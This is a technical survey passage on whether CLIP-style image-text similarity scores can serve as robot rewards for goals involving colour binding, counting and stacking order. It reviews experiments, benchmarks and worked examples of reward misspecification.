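Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings largely preserve which object has which colour. Linear classifiers could reliably recover a given object's colour from either encoder's embedding of a two-object scene, which would not be possible if the embedding were just a sum of the scene's concepts (see the first section).

As scenes grew to as many as ten rendered objects, accuracy stayed above 80% for text embeddings but fell from about 90% to about 60% for image embeddings. Part of the drop may come from stricter marking, because a scene with several cubes counted as correct only if the classifier named all their colours. A reward would still get a weaker signal about colour from a cluttered table than from a tray with two objects.

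A second experiment is less conclusive than it looks. Koishigarina and colleagues rendered crowds of green spheres and red cubes, with a single red sphere in half of the images, and trained a linear classifier to detect the red sphere. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in view, while CLIP's accuracy in choosing between two captions stayed at chance. They argue that a bag of concepts would barely change with the extra object, since "red" and "sphere" are already present. But the change could be detectable if the bag is a sum that reflects how often each concept appears. Red things outnumber cubes by one only when the red sphere is present, and a linear classifier can use that difference without any binding.

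The two-object result is enough to raise the question of why the image-text score does so badly. The score-gap formula from the first section helps here. Let the image embeddings of the intended and the swapped tray be *m* + *w* and *m* − *w*, as before. Split the texts in the same way, with *n* + *v* for "a red block and a blue bowl" and *n* − *v* for "a blue block and a red bowl". The score gap for the first goal text is

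$$\Delta = 2\,w\cdot n + 2\,w\cdot v$$

The first term favours the same image whichever pairing the text names. Only *w* · *v* reflects the pairing. The first term changes sign for the opposite goal, so the reward ranks the trays correctly under both goals only if *w* · *v* is larger than |*w* · *n*|.

A test with one image and two captions has a different source of error, a general preference for one caption, which adds *m* · *v*. CLIP's near-chance results on swapped captions show that *w* · *v* is small compared with |*m* · *v*|. A reward depends on how *w* · *v* compares with |*w* · *n*|, which these results do not show.

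The classifiers' weights give more direct evidence, because they indicate the directions that encode colour assignments. Koishigarina and colleagues computed the cosine between the image and text weights on three sets of rendered scenes and got 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09. Both encoders represent which colour belongs to which object, but in largely unrelated directions, which makes *w* · *v* small. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found the same kind of mismatch for left and right.

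### A linear repair

If the directions merely fail to line up, a fixed linear map might bring them together. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained one matrix *A* that acts on the text embedding, so that the score becomes

$$f(x)\cdot A\,g(l)$$

They trained *A* with CLIP's contrastive loss and added a caption with swapped attributes for every correct one. The table compares the results with plain CLIP. They trained the models for photographs on COCO. CLEVR scenes show simple shapes, and the two PUG sets show coloured animals. SugarCrepe is a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent, sensible sentences.

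| Test | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP with matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR scenes, colours swapped | 50% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR, attributes swapped | 50% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE, colours swapped | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| ARO attribution, photographs | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| What'sUp, spatial relations | 25% | 31% | 31% |

On rendered scenes the repair nearly solves the problem, and the cosine between the two sets of classifier weights rises to between 0.65 and 0.78. The gain on photographs is much smaller. Spatial accuracy on What'sUp did not change until the matrix was trained on half of that benchmark, which raised accuracy on the other half to 54%. Learning to match colours with objects therefore does not carry over to matching relations.

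The experiment also offers some support for the hypothesis about retrieval, because training improved binding when the batches required it but barely did otherwise. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained matrices without the swapped captions. On CLEVR scenes, accuracy was still 95%, probably because there are only 192 possible combinations of two coloured shapes, so an ordinary batch already contains many near-swaps. On COCO photographs, ordinary batches left ARO attribution at 64%, one point above plain CLIP, and lowered accuracy on the Flickr30k order test from 60% to 42%.

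The matrix makes CLIP worse at recognising single objects. After training on COCO, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell from 56% to 46%. A more serious problem for a robot is that the matrix fails on colour-object pairs missing from its training images. On a dataset that leaves out some pairs, such as brown cubes, accuracy was 1.29%. Earlier researchers had got 0.25% by fine-tuning all of CLIP. Both results are worse than guessing, perhaps because the missing pairs had appeared in training only in wrong captions. When every pair appeared somewhere in training, the matrix reached 94.3% on new scenes. A designer who wants a reward for "a red block and a blue bowl" would therefore need training images of red blocks and blue bowls, although not necessarily together.

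### Why the pairing is hard to read out

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* looks for the reason in how CLIP embeds a scene. For each object, such as a red cube, the paper estimates a vector by averaging the embeddings of all two-object scenes that contain the object in a given position. The sum of two object vectors approximates the embedding of a scene with both objects. On one set of rendered animals, these sums accounted for 84% of the variance in the image embeddings, while sums of separate colour and animal vectors accounted for 71%. Most of the embedding therefore behaves like a bag of concepts, and a smaller part is specific to whole objects.

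The object vectors can also be used to edit the embedding of a CLEVR scene. Subtracting the vector for one coloured shape from the embedding and adding the vector for another gave a result that matched the edited scene almost every time.

A removal experiment links binding to these vectors. Subtracting the concept vectors left whole objects readable, as the first section reported, but subtracting the object vectors cut accuracy to 2% for single concepts and 1% for whole objects. Subtracting the vectors of objects that were not in the scene had little effect. This suggests that a linear classifier can recover the pairing because each object contributes its own vector.

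This structure can be written as an extension of the additive model. Let a coloured object contribute a colour vector, a shape vector and an interaction vector that belongs to the particular combination:

$$u_{c,k} = a_c + b_k + m_{c,k}$$

For the two trays, the colour and shape vectors cancel. Ignoring the scaling to length 1, what remains is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_{\text{red,block}} + m_{\text{blue,bowl}} - m_{\text{blue,block}} - m_{\text{red,bowl}}\big)$$

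The interaction vectors contain all the information about binding. To match images to texts for a new pairing of colour and object, the image and text encoders must have compatible interaction vectors for that pairing.

In CLIP, these vectors seem to follow no simple rule. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* describes small neural networks trained to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects' colours and shapes. For scenes of objects absent from training, linear classifiers could usually identify single concepts from the predicted embedding, with an accuracy above 80% once training covered more than 30% of the objects. For whole objects, accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings never exceeded 20%. CLIP's encodings of a red cube and a blue sphere are therefore little help in predicting how it encodes a blue cube. If each encoder has memorised its own vector for each combination,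 the two encoders' vectors need not match for a combination that neither has seen. This would explain the 1.29% above, although the experiments do not prove that the lack of a simple rule causes the mismatch.

Contrastive training can produce encoders that bind properties to the right objects. The same paper trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, using a contrastive loss and cosine similarity. It tested them on objects with new combinations of properties, with wrong answers that swapped properties between the two objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them to reach high accuracy. With 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share seen in training from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

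The encoders that succeeded combined concepts by something close to multiplication. In a simple version, the interaction vector is the element-by-element product of a colour vector *p* and a shape vector *q*, which gives

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{red}} - p_{\text{blue}})\odot(q_{\text{block}} - q_{\text{bowl}})$$

where ⊙ is that product. A new pairing needs no new vector, because the encoder already has one for each colour and each shape. The version that fitted best was more complicated and multiplied the vectors of both objects together. In the main experiments both encoders processed lists of symbols, and further tests used simple images. Whether photographs and web captions could provide enough combinations for the same effect is unknown.

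### Does a proof rule binding out?

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang and colleagues give a proof, questioned in the first section, that a CLIP-type space cannot represent both contents and bindings. They make the same claim about spatial relations. Both proofs start from conditions that an ideal space should meet. One is the condition on contents described in the first section. Another is that two images of one object in different colours must lie closer together than images of two different objects.

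Binding adds three conditions. Images of the same object in two colours must have different embeddings, an image of a red car must lie closer to the word "red" than an image of a black car does, and images with swapped colour-object pairings must have different embeddings. The proof then assumes that a colour shifts the embedding of every suitable object in the same way. In the notation above, this sets every interaction vector *m* to zero, so images with swapped pairings have the same embedding, which contradicts the third condition. As the first section explained, the conditions do not imply this assumption.

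The proof for spatial relations has a similar gap. It requires images with the same objects in different places or relations to have different embeddings, and images that share a place or a relation to be more similar than images that share neither. Suppose images 1 and 2 show objects *x* and *y* in the same part of the frame but in opposite order, while images 1 and 3 show them in the same order but in different parts of the frame. Each embedding is a common part for *x* and *y* plus a small vector *e* for the layout. The conditions require *e*₁ to have a positive dot product with both *e*₂ and *e*₃.

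Kang and colleagues choose each *e* to maximise similarity to the captions that fit the image, minus similarity to those that do not. With *t*₁ and *t*₂ for two captions about place and *t*₃ for one about order, this gives

$$e_1 \propto t_1+t_2+t_3,\qquad e_2 \propto t_1+t_2-t_3,\qquad e_3 \propto -t_1-t_2+t_3$$

Since *e*₃ is the opposite of *e*₂, *e*₁ cannot have a positive dot product with both. But this contradiction comes from how the vectors were chosen, and other vectors meet the conditions. For example, *a*₁ and *a*₂ can represent the two places, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the two orders, with all four vectors perpendicular to one another. Then *e*₁ = *a*₁ + *b*₁, *e*₂ = *a*₁ + *b*₂ and *e*₃ = *a*₂ + *b*₁ have the required positive dot products. This takes four dimensions, and CLIP's embeddings have 512 or more.

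The proof therefore does not establish that a CLIP-style reward must give swapped states nearly equal scores, and it fits poorly with the measurements. Kang and colleagues conclude that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot restore the missing properties. If images with swapped colours had the same embedding, no matrix could separate them, yet Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix reached 95%. The encoders trained from scratch are a more general counterexample, because they recognised both concepts and whole objects by cosine similarity alone.

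To support their conclusion, Kang and colleagues report that fine-tuning CLIP and training a new scoring network on its embeddings both left accuracy on What'sUp at about 25%, which is chance. Both attempts concerned spatial relations and used synthetic training images. Koishigarina and colleagues reached their 54% by training on photographs from the same benchmark, so the difference may lie in the training data.

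The argument is more convincing as a description of what training favours. If an image embedding only has to lie close to the words for the image's contents, a plain sum can do well, and CLIP's scores on swapped captions look much as a sum would predict.

To address this, Kang and colleagues replace the single vector with a grid of similarities between every word of the text and every patch of the image, and train a small network to score the grid. This raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind and from 61.8% to 68.1% on ARO attribution. NegCLIP, which keeps the single vector but trains on shuffled captions, scored higher on ARO attribution, at 72.4%.

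### Colour mistakes by robots

Published robot failures with colour tend to involve the other two errors. In *CLIP-RT*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a CLIP model with about a billion parameters to control a robot arm, using demonstrations and no reward. At each step, the model compares the camera image and the instruction with a list of sentences such as "move the arm left", and the robot carries out the motion described by the most similar sentence. When told to point to the blue dice, the robot pointed at the red one. They describe such mistakes as occasional but give no rate.

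This is a case of acting on the wrong object. Both candidates were dice, so there was no second kind of object with which a colour could have been wrongly paired. The design of the policy may have contributed. CLIP-RT adds the embedding of the image to that of the instruction before comparing the sum with a motion sentence *z*. Its preference between two motions is therefore

$$f(x)\cdot(z_{\text{left}}-z_{\text{right}}) + g(l)\cdot(z_{\text{left}}-z_{\text{right}})$$

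If the blue die is on the left, the sum must be positive for "blue" and negative for "red". If the dice change places, the signs must reverse. No sum of an image term and an instruction term can have the right sign in all four cases. The policy can partly avoid this problem because it chooses among many motion sentences, including several for the same direction. But choosing an object by colour requires the image and instruction to interact, and in this score they interact only through the choice of the highest-scoring sentence.

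In a second case, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Language-Conditioned Robot Manipulation*, observed that CLIP may locate a brown block when the command is to pick the grey one. The more likely error here is a misread colour. Both objects are blocks, and grey and brown can look alike under a camera, so CLIP could make this mistake without confusing which colour belongs to which object.

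Their own system was also tested on instructions that do combine two colours with two kinds of object, such as "put the brown blocks in a cyan bowl". It splits the sentence into a phrase for the block and a phrase for the bowl and scores each object separately, so no single embedding has to encode which colour belongs to which object. In simulation, with colours absent from training, it succeeded in 82% of attempts after one demonstration and 92.6% after 20, compared with 6% and 41.7% for CLIPort. The comparison does not isolate binding, because the new system also fine-tuned CLIP and may have become better at recognising unfamiliar colours.

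## Counting: three cups, not two or four

"Exactly three cups" rules out both two cups and four, while "at least three cups" allows four. The phrase "three cups" can mean either, so a designer has to decide which one the reward should express. For some tasks, more is better. *VLMgineer* (2025), on robot tools designed by vision-language models, includes a task of lifting as many small spheres as possible. A score that grows with every sphere suits that task, but it would push the robot past the goal if the task required an exact count.

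"Three cups on the tray" is a count within a region. Suppose six cups stand on a table and the whole table is in view. Moving a cup onto the tray leaves six cups in the image, so the reward has to depend on which cups are on the tray, and CLIP-style models are weak at spatial relations. If only the tray is in view, moving a cup onto it changes the number of cups in the image.

A test of exact counting also needs more than three cups within reach. With only three, a robot that keeps adding cups until none are left will end with the right number.

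### A count joined to a layout

The goal text "three cups in a row" sets two conditions, one on the number of cups and one on their layout, and a scene can meet one without the other. Four cups in a line meet only the layout condition, while three cups in a triangle meet only the number condition. Two cups always lie on a line, so three is the smallest number for which the layout can fail.

A score can reflect one condition of a goal and largely miss the other. In the first section's example, a row of three cups scored 1 and a row of four scored 0.997. Three scattered cups have the vector (3, 0) instead of (3, 1) and score 0.949. Scattering the cups lowers the score by 0.051 and adding a fourth cup lowers it by 0.003, so this reward is about 17 times as sensitive to the layout as to the extra cup. A row of four cups would therefore score higher than three cups in a triangle.

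Scoring the two conditions separately avoids this confusion. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) describes a real-robot task in which picking and placing three cups earns up to six points. Two more points depend on whether the final arrangement is orderly and the handles face outward. However, the task does not test counting, because there are no spare cups.

### A reward that keeps rising

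A simpler version of the additive model shows how a reward can overshoot. Let "cup" and "table" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the text embedding of "three cups" register only "cup". A scene of *n* cups on a table is then (*n*, 1), the text is (1, 0), and the reward is

$$r(n) = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+1}}$$

| Cups on the table | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.949 |
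| 4 | 0.970 |
| 6 | 0.986 |

The reward rises with each added cup because each one makes the table a smaller part of the scene. With three cups as the goal, a scene with three cups correctly scores 0.054 higher than one with two, but incorrectly scores 0.021 lower than one with four.

Other objects lower the score. If a plate and a spoon each add a perpendicular vector, three cups beside them score 3/√12 = 0.866, which is lower than the score for two cups on an otherwise empty table. The robot could then raise its reward by clearing away the plate. Kang and colleagues measured a similar effect in CLIP. The more labelled objects a COCO photograph contained, the lower its average similarity to the labels of those objects. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs were about as similar to the labels as images of random noise were.

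A text vector of (3, 1) would make this reward peak at three cups, but the peak would depend on the table. If the table contributed a vector of length 2, perhaps because it filled more of the image, the reward would peak at six cups, because it would be measuring the ratio of cup to table.

For a proper peak, the encoders need to treat the third cup differently from the fourth. Let $e_n$ be the embedding of an image with *n* cups, scaled to length 1, and *t* the embedding of "three cups". The reward prefers three to both neighbours only if

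$$t\cdot(e_3-e_2) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad t\cdot(e_4-e_3) < 0$$

The score must rise when a third cup is added and fall when a fourth is added. An image encoder could make this possible by representing each number with a separate direction in embedding space, which the text encoder would have to match. Both changes in score must also be larger than the variation caused by irrelevant features of the image.

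*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats CLIP's text embeddings as linear classifiers, each of which must recognise its concept whatever else the image contains. The classifier for "three" should therefore work for cups and blocks, on empty and cluttered tables.

### Is there a "three" in the embedding?

*Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's embeddings of images with different numbers of randomly placed circles. In nine CLIP models, these embeddings were similar. Neighbouring number words also had similar embeddings. If "three cups" and "four cups" have nearly the same embedding, the two goals produce nearly the same reward, so it cannot peak at three cups for the first goal and four cups for the second.

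They also scored the circle images against "fewer" and "more". Most models' scores changed little with the number of circles. Two larger models' scores changed more, but followed the same trend for both words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CLIP cannot understand quantity in images. The distances don't support so strong a conclusion, because a small difference between embeddings can still be readable, as the results on colour showed.

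More recently, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) did find a consistent difference. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, they studied 46 image encoders with pictures of dots, rendered spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. Within each kind of picture, they paired images of two with similar images of three, subtracted the embeddings, and measured how well each difference aligned with the average of the others. The alignment was better than chance for every encoder and every kind of picture.

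The direction transferred less well between kinds of picture, beating chance in 46.9% of the tests. For one CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.72 within spheres and 0.51 within dots, but only 0.21 to 0.29 between spheres and dots. A SigLIP model did better on that last comparison, with 0.49 to 0.54.

A consistent step from two cups to three does not require a representation of number. The additive model also produces this step, because a third cup always changes (2, 1) to (3, 1). To find the basis for a peak at three, an experiment would have to compare this step with the step from three to four, then check both against the text embedding. Sonthalia and colleagues examined only the step from two to three, and only in images.

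### Teaching CLIP to count

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) introduced CountBench, the benchmark that later studies still use. It has 540 web images, 60 for each number from two to ten, with captions that state the number correctly. For each image, the model chooses between the original caption and eight copies that contain the other numbers, so guessing gives 11.1%. The smallest standard CLIP model, CLIP-B/32, got 31.67%.

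Paiss and colleagues suspected two causes. Captions rarely give exact numbers for larger groups, and a model can usually match an image to its caption from the kinds of objects alone. They therefore collected captions containing a number word from "two" to "ten" and used an object detector to keep only those whose number matched the image. This left about 37,000 examples for each number up to six, falling to 1,500 for ten. During fine-tuning, they gave each of these images a second caption with a wrong number and added a loss

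$$L_{\text{count}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{i_k\cdot t_k}}{e^{i_k\cdot t_k}+e^{i_k\cdot t'_k}}$$

where $i_k$ is the image embedding, $t_k$ the correct caption's embedding and $t'_k$ the wrong one's. The ordinary contrastive loss continued alongside it.

| Training of CLIP-B/32 | CountBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.67% |
| Fine-tuned on general web data | 32.94% |
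| Verified counting data, no counting loss | 44.26% |
| Counting loss, number captions not verified | 49.81% |
| Counting loss and verified data | 75.93% |

Accuracy on ImageNet was about the same as the original model's (64.06% compared with 62.93%), so the improvement in counting did not reduce the model's general ability to recognise objects. The average counting error fell from 1.53 to 0.49. Since about 24% of the answers were still wrong, those answers were off by two on average.

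The method seems to need a lot of data. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce it with 2,000 counting images instead of about 200,000, and batches of 5 instead of 32,768. The best version scored 28.88%, compared with 27.5% without this training, and some versions scored below that baseline.

CountBench tests whether a model matches an image to the right caption, whereas a robot's reward compares different images against the same caption. For three and four cups, the score gap is again 2*w* · *n* + 2*w* · *v*, where only the second term depends on the number in the text. The counting loss compares two captions that share *n*, so it raises *w* · *v* but puts no direct limit on *w* · *n*. The first term can still favour four cups under either text, as in the worked example. A model could therefore do well on CountBench and still reward a robot for adding a fourth cup.

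Paiss and colleagues also tested CLIP the way a reward uses it, by holding the text fixed and comparing images, though they did not measure accuracy. They searched a large image collection with texts such as "a photo of six dogs" and looked at the five highest-scoring images. For numbers above three, the original CLIP often returned images with arbitrary numbers of objects, and often returned the same images for different numbers. Sometimes it chose pictures with the numeral written on them. The fine-tuned model mostly returned images with the right number of objects. Three cups may therefore be an easier goal than six, but these searches did not compare two, three and four objects in otherwise identical scenes.

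Layout can still interfere with counting after a model has been trained specifically to count. The fine-tuned model failed on some images whose objects were arranged in a grid typical of a different number. Many training images for the higher numbers also showed simple, flat collections of objects, unlike a table seen from an angle.

### Counting with newer models

Larger contrastive models trained on more data do better on CountBench. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a family of public CLIP models trained on LAION, in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026). They shortened each caption to a number and an object, such as "3 light bulbs", and used the 507 CountBench images still available. People got all 507 right. The table also gives the same models' accuracy on four What'sUp relations.

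| OpenCLIP model | Counting (guessing: 11.1%) | Spatial relations (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 43.4% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 27.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.1% | 28.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 59.0% | 28.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.0% | 26.0% |

The counting figures are probably too favourable, because CountBench's images come from LAION and the models may have trained on them. Even so, counting improves with scale, while spatial accuracy does not. In a larger comparison of 32 OpenCLIP models, Kamath and colleagues found that counting errors fell as training compute grew, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute.

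The training captions may explain part of the difference. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of LAION's captions count objects visible in the image, compared with 0.1% that describe a spatial relation. People tend to write "a group of cats" when nobody needs to know that there are six. *CountVideoBench* (2026) claims that image-text training provides essentially no supervision for number. This is too strong for LAION, since 1.7% of two billion captions is more than 30 million. But training probably includes few batches in which only the number distinguishes the right caption from a wrong one.

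Some models that answer in words can now count far larger groups. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number for all test images of fewer than 60 dots. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 72% of them and GPT-5 mini for 48%. Mixed scenes may be harder. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports that models of that time had more trouble when several kinds of objects appeared together.

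Another approach keeps CLIP but does not rely on its single image vector. *CLIP-Count* (2023) uses the features of individual image patches to estimate how densely objects fill each part of the image. *T2ICount* (2025) uses an image-generating diffusion model instead, and reports an average error 25.9% lower than that of the best earlier CLIP-based counter. If *c* is the estimated number of cups, a reward of −|*c* − 3| is highest when *c* is 3, but it is only as accurate as the estimate and is no longer a CLIP-style reward.

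### Robots that have to stop at a number

Several recent robot benchmarks require an exact number, but many hide it from the camera to test memory. In *RoboMME* (2026), the robot puts a set number of cubes of each colour into an opaque bin, then presses a button to finish. In a simulated task from *Workspace Models* (2026), the robot must place exactly five cubes in a bowl where it cannot see them. In *KeyMemVLA* (2026), blocks disappear after the robot drops them into one of two bins, and new ones replace them on the table. *Remember Smarter* (2026) uses button presses, and one extra press counts as a failure. In all these tasks, the final camera image does not show the number, so even a perfect image-text score could not check it.

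*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes a task with a visible count, in which the robot must stack two, three or four blocks of a given colour. Four blocks of that colour and four others are available, so the robot can stack too many. The task succeeds once the requested number is in the stacking region and the gripper is empty. If three blocks are requested, a robot that was going to stack four could meet this condition after placing the third. The button in *RoboMME* prevents this because the robot must press it to signal that it has finished.

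A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a robot on a counting goal with a CLIP-style reward, though earlier papers may include one. The prediction that such a robot would add too many cups therefore rests on the additive model and on tests with still images.

In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) tested how language models choose actions when an instruction specifies a quantity. They recorded 85 situations with a real robot and described each one to four models, only in text, as a list of possible objects or actions. The models had to return the exact choice. The test used no camera images or rewards, so it cannot show whether a CLIP-style score peaks at the right number.

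The evidence from Liu and colleagues on errors of quantity is also limited. They combine a required number with an object to exclude from the set, a forbidden action on an object, or both. Accuracy was 96 to 100% for a number with an exclusion and 91 to 93% for a number with a prohibition, but they don't report wrong quantities separately. Their sample instructions also name the objects to choose, as in "exactly 1 object: object_4", so a model can copy the answer without counting. This may explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored 5% with an exclusion and a prohibition but 34% when the instruction added a number.

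## What a small score gap does to the behaviour a robot learns

The tests described so far score images that someone else has made. A robot in training makes its own images. For the goal text "a red block on a blue block", the argument from near-equal scores to wrong behaviour has four premises:

1. The robot can reach the swapped state, in which the blue block lies on the red one.
2. The swapped state scores nearly as high as the intended one, and both score higher than the start.
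3. Something else that affects the total reward, such as the time a task takes or the posture of the arm, favours the swapped state by more than the score gap.
4. The learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest total reward.

If all four conditions are true, the robot learns to build the wrong stack. Any of them can be false in a particular task, and then a near-tie in scores may do no harm.

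### When the robot cannot build the wrong stack

The best reply to the argument is that the start state and the task can prevent the robot from reaching the swapped state. If the blue block is bolted to the table, the robot can build only the intended stack, so the reward only has to score that stack above two separate blocks. Likewise, a robot with only one red block and one blue bowl within reach cannot swap their colours, and a robot with only three cups cannot add a fourth.

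A designer can often arrange this, but then the bolt determines the order of the blocks, whatever the goal text says. If the user changes the text to "a blue block on a red block", the robot can still build only the original stack, which is now the wrong one, so changing the text is not enough to give the robot a new task.

The robot's initial policy also matters when the robot can reach both states. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, fine-tuned a simulated robot to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The reward came from Robometer, a model trained to judge robot videos against an instruction, rather than from a CLIP-style model. Before fine-tuning, the robot chose a cube by its position. Fine-tuning raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in one of three cube placements and eliminated this mistake in the other two.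 Luo and colleagues had used the initial policy's attempts and the scores of those attempts to predict which placement would get worse.

### The reversed stack missing from Reward-Zero

Whether the swapped stack scores nearly as high is something to measure. The relation tests on photographs suggest that it does, but frames from a robot task would be better evidence. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, come close to providing it, because one of their goal texts is "The red cube is stacked on the green cube". They measure progress with CLIP as

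$$P(s) = 0.7\cos\big(f(x(s)),\, g(l)\big) - 0.3\cos\big(f(x(s)),\, f(x(s_0))\big)$$

The second term lowers the score of images that resemble the first frame, $x(s_0)$.

The test used six successful runs of five simulated tasks, with frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100% of completion. The computed reward was clearly positive for 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames (72%), and it was positive from the first frame to the last in all six runs. The score rose at every step in only two of the six runs.

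CLIP's score tends to rise along a correct run, but the evidence is modest. CLIP got 13 of 18 steps right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Part of the rise is also unrelated to the goal text. The first frame has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the penalty is largest there and shrinks as soon as anything in the image changes. Knocking the cubes off the table would also shrink it. If this effect alone explains a rise at the first step of every run, CLIP got only 7 of the other 12 steps right.

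The test cannot show whether CLIP distinguishes a red cube on a green one from a green cube on a red one, because all the frames came from successful runs and the reversed stack never appears. Scoring one image of the reversed stack would have given the score gap. That gap would probably be small, because the cubes fill few pixels and the score varied less for stacking than for tasks with large visible changes, such as opening a drawer. The weight of 0.7 shrinks it further. If both stacks differ equally from the first frame, a raw gap of 0.001 becomes 0.0007, which is below the 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues require before they count a step as progress.

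Their training results do not settle the question either. They added the CLIP signal to hand-made rewards and report faster, more stable learning than with the hand-made rewards alone. The named task for which they present a learning curve is a four-legged robot walking to a target. In a stacking task, a hand-made reward can already specify which cube belongs on top, so CLIP only has to help the robot get there sooner. The experiment supports using CLIP as an aid to learning, but it does not test whether CLIP alone can judge the stacking order.

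### A hundred steps with two blocks

A robot can learn to build the wrong stack even when the score ranks the right one higher. In an invented example, the robot's goal is to put a red block on a blue one, and it collects the raw score at each of 100 steps. The score is 0.270 while the blocks are apart, 0.279 for the swapped stack and 0.280 for the intended one. The blue block is closer to the gripper, so the robot can build the swapped stack in 30 steps, while the intended one takes 40. The swapped stack therefore earns a higher total over the attempt, 27.63 against 27.60.

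| | Swapped stack | Intended stack |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before the stack is complete | 30 × 0.270 = 8.10 | 40 × 0.270 = 10.80 |
| Reward afterwards | 70 × 0.279 = 19.53 | 60 × 0.280 = 16.80 |
| Return | 27.63 | 27.60 |

The wrong stack gives a total reward 0.03 higher than the intended one. The intended stack takes ten more steps, during which the robot misses 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 in reward, and its higher score adds only 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 over the remaining 60 steps.

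With *T* steps in an attempt, a stack that is complete after *t* steps and scores *r* adds

$$(T-t)(r - 0.270)$$

to what the robot would get for doing nothing. By this formula, the intended stack wins if the robot can build it in fewer than 37 steps, or if attempts last longer than 130 steps. Long attempts therefore help. Discounting makes matters worse, because it reduces the value of the later steps in which the gap pays off. Rocamonde and colleagues trained their humanoid with 100-step attempts and a discount factor γ of 0.95. With these settings, the swapped stack would win as soon as the intended one took more than about two extra steps.

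A designer can remove the penalty for delay by rewarding only the final image. If rewards are not discounted, rewarding the change in score at each step has the same effect, because the changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. The intended stack then gets the higher total reward, but only by 0.001.

A yes-or-no reward can remove this margin. If both stacks pass the threshold, both receive a reward of 1, and discounting favours whichever the robot completes sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.74 after 30 steps and 0.67 after 40. In the method of Baumli and colleagues, the attempt also ends as soon as the reward is 1, so a robot that had built the wrong stack could not correct it.

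The example also contradicts Rocamonde and colleagues' claim that, for tasks with a clear goal state, the quality of the best policy under a CLIP-style reward depends entirely on the reward's correlation with the true one. Suppose half of the stored images show the intended stack, 49% show separate blocks and 1% show the swapped stack. With the scores above, the correlation is 0.98, but the policy with the highest return builds the swapped stack.

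### Getting stuck in a state that looks right

A robot that has learned to build the wrong stack may also find it hard to learn anything better. Suppose it takes 50 steps to take the wrong stack apart and build the right one. At a score of 0.270, the robot loses 50 × 0.009 = 0.45 in reward over those steps. The right stack then gains it only 0.001 per step, so it needs another 450 steps to make up this loss. The wrong stack is a local optimum, where small changes in behaviour lower the return even if a very different policy would raise it.

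Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, observed simulated robot arms getting stuck in this way. They call rewards from image-text models "fuzzy" because these capture roughly what a task is about but miss details. In a door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper should be after opening the door, without touching the handle. In a window task, the arm came close to the window but again did not touch the handle.

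They compared several rewards on ten tasks from Meta-world, a standard set of simulated arm tasks. The "true reward" is the simulator's reward for actual success. LIV is an image-text model designed for robot learning.

| Reward | Average success, ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Image-text similarity only | 0% |
| True reward only | 37% |
| True reward plus CLIP similarity | 38% |
| True reward plus LIV similarity | 28% |
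| FuRL with CLIP | 70% |
| FuRL with LIV | 76% |

An added similarity score can do harm even when the true reward is also present and the score's weight is small (LIV's was 0.05). Until the first success, the true reward is the same in every state, so the similarity score is the only part of the reward that varies. It can therefore keep the arm away from the states where it would succeed.

Fu and colleagues also plotted similarity scores for 50 runs of an expert policy and 50 runs of a partly trained policy that never succeeded. The two sets of curves overlapped considerably, and some states in the failed runs scored at least as high as the expert's finished state.

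FuRL addresses the problem in two ways. A second agent that learns only from the true reward takes turns controlling the arm, which helps it leave local optima. Small networks on top of the embeddings also learn to score images from successful runs above images from failed ones, using the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; r(\text{failed}) - r(\text{successful}) + \delta\big)$$

where δ is the required margin. If the failed runs included reversed stacks, this training could widen the score gap. But it needs a true success signal to sort the runs, and a designer who had one for stacking would have less need of CLIP.

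These results are only indirect evidence about relations and binding, because none of the ten instructions names two objects whose roles the robot could swap. Fu and colleagues leave compositional instructions to future work. Two tasks, placing a puck and inserting a peg, stayed at 0% success with every reward, including the true one, so those failures are not evidence against the similarity score.

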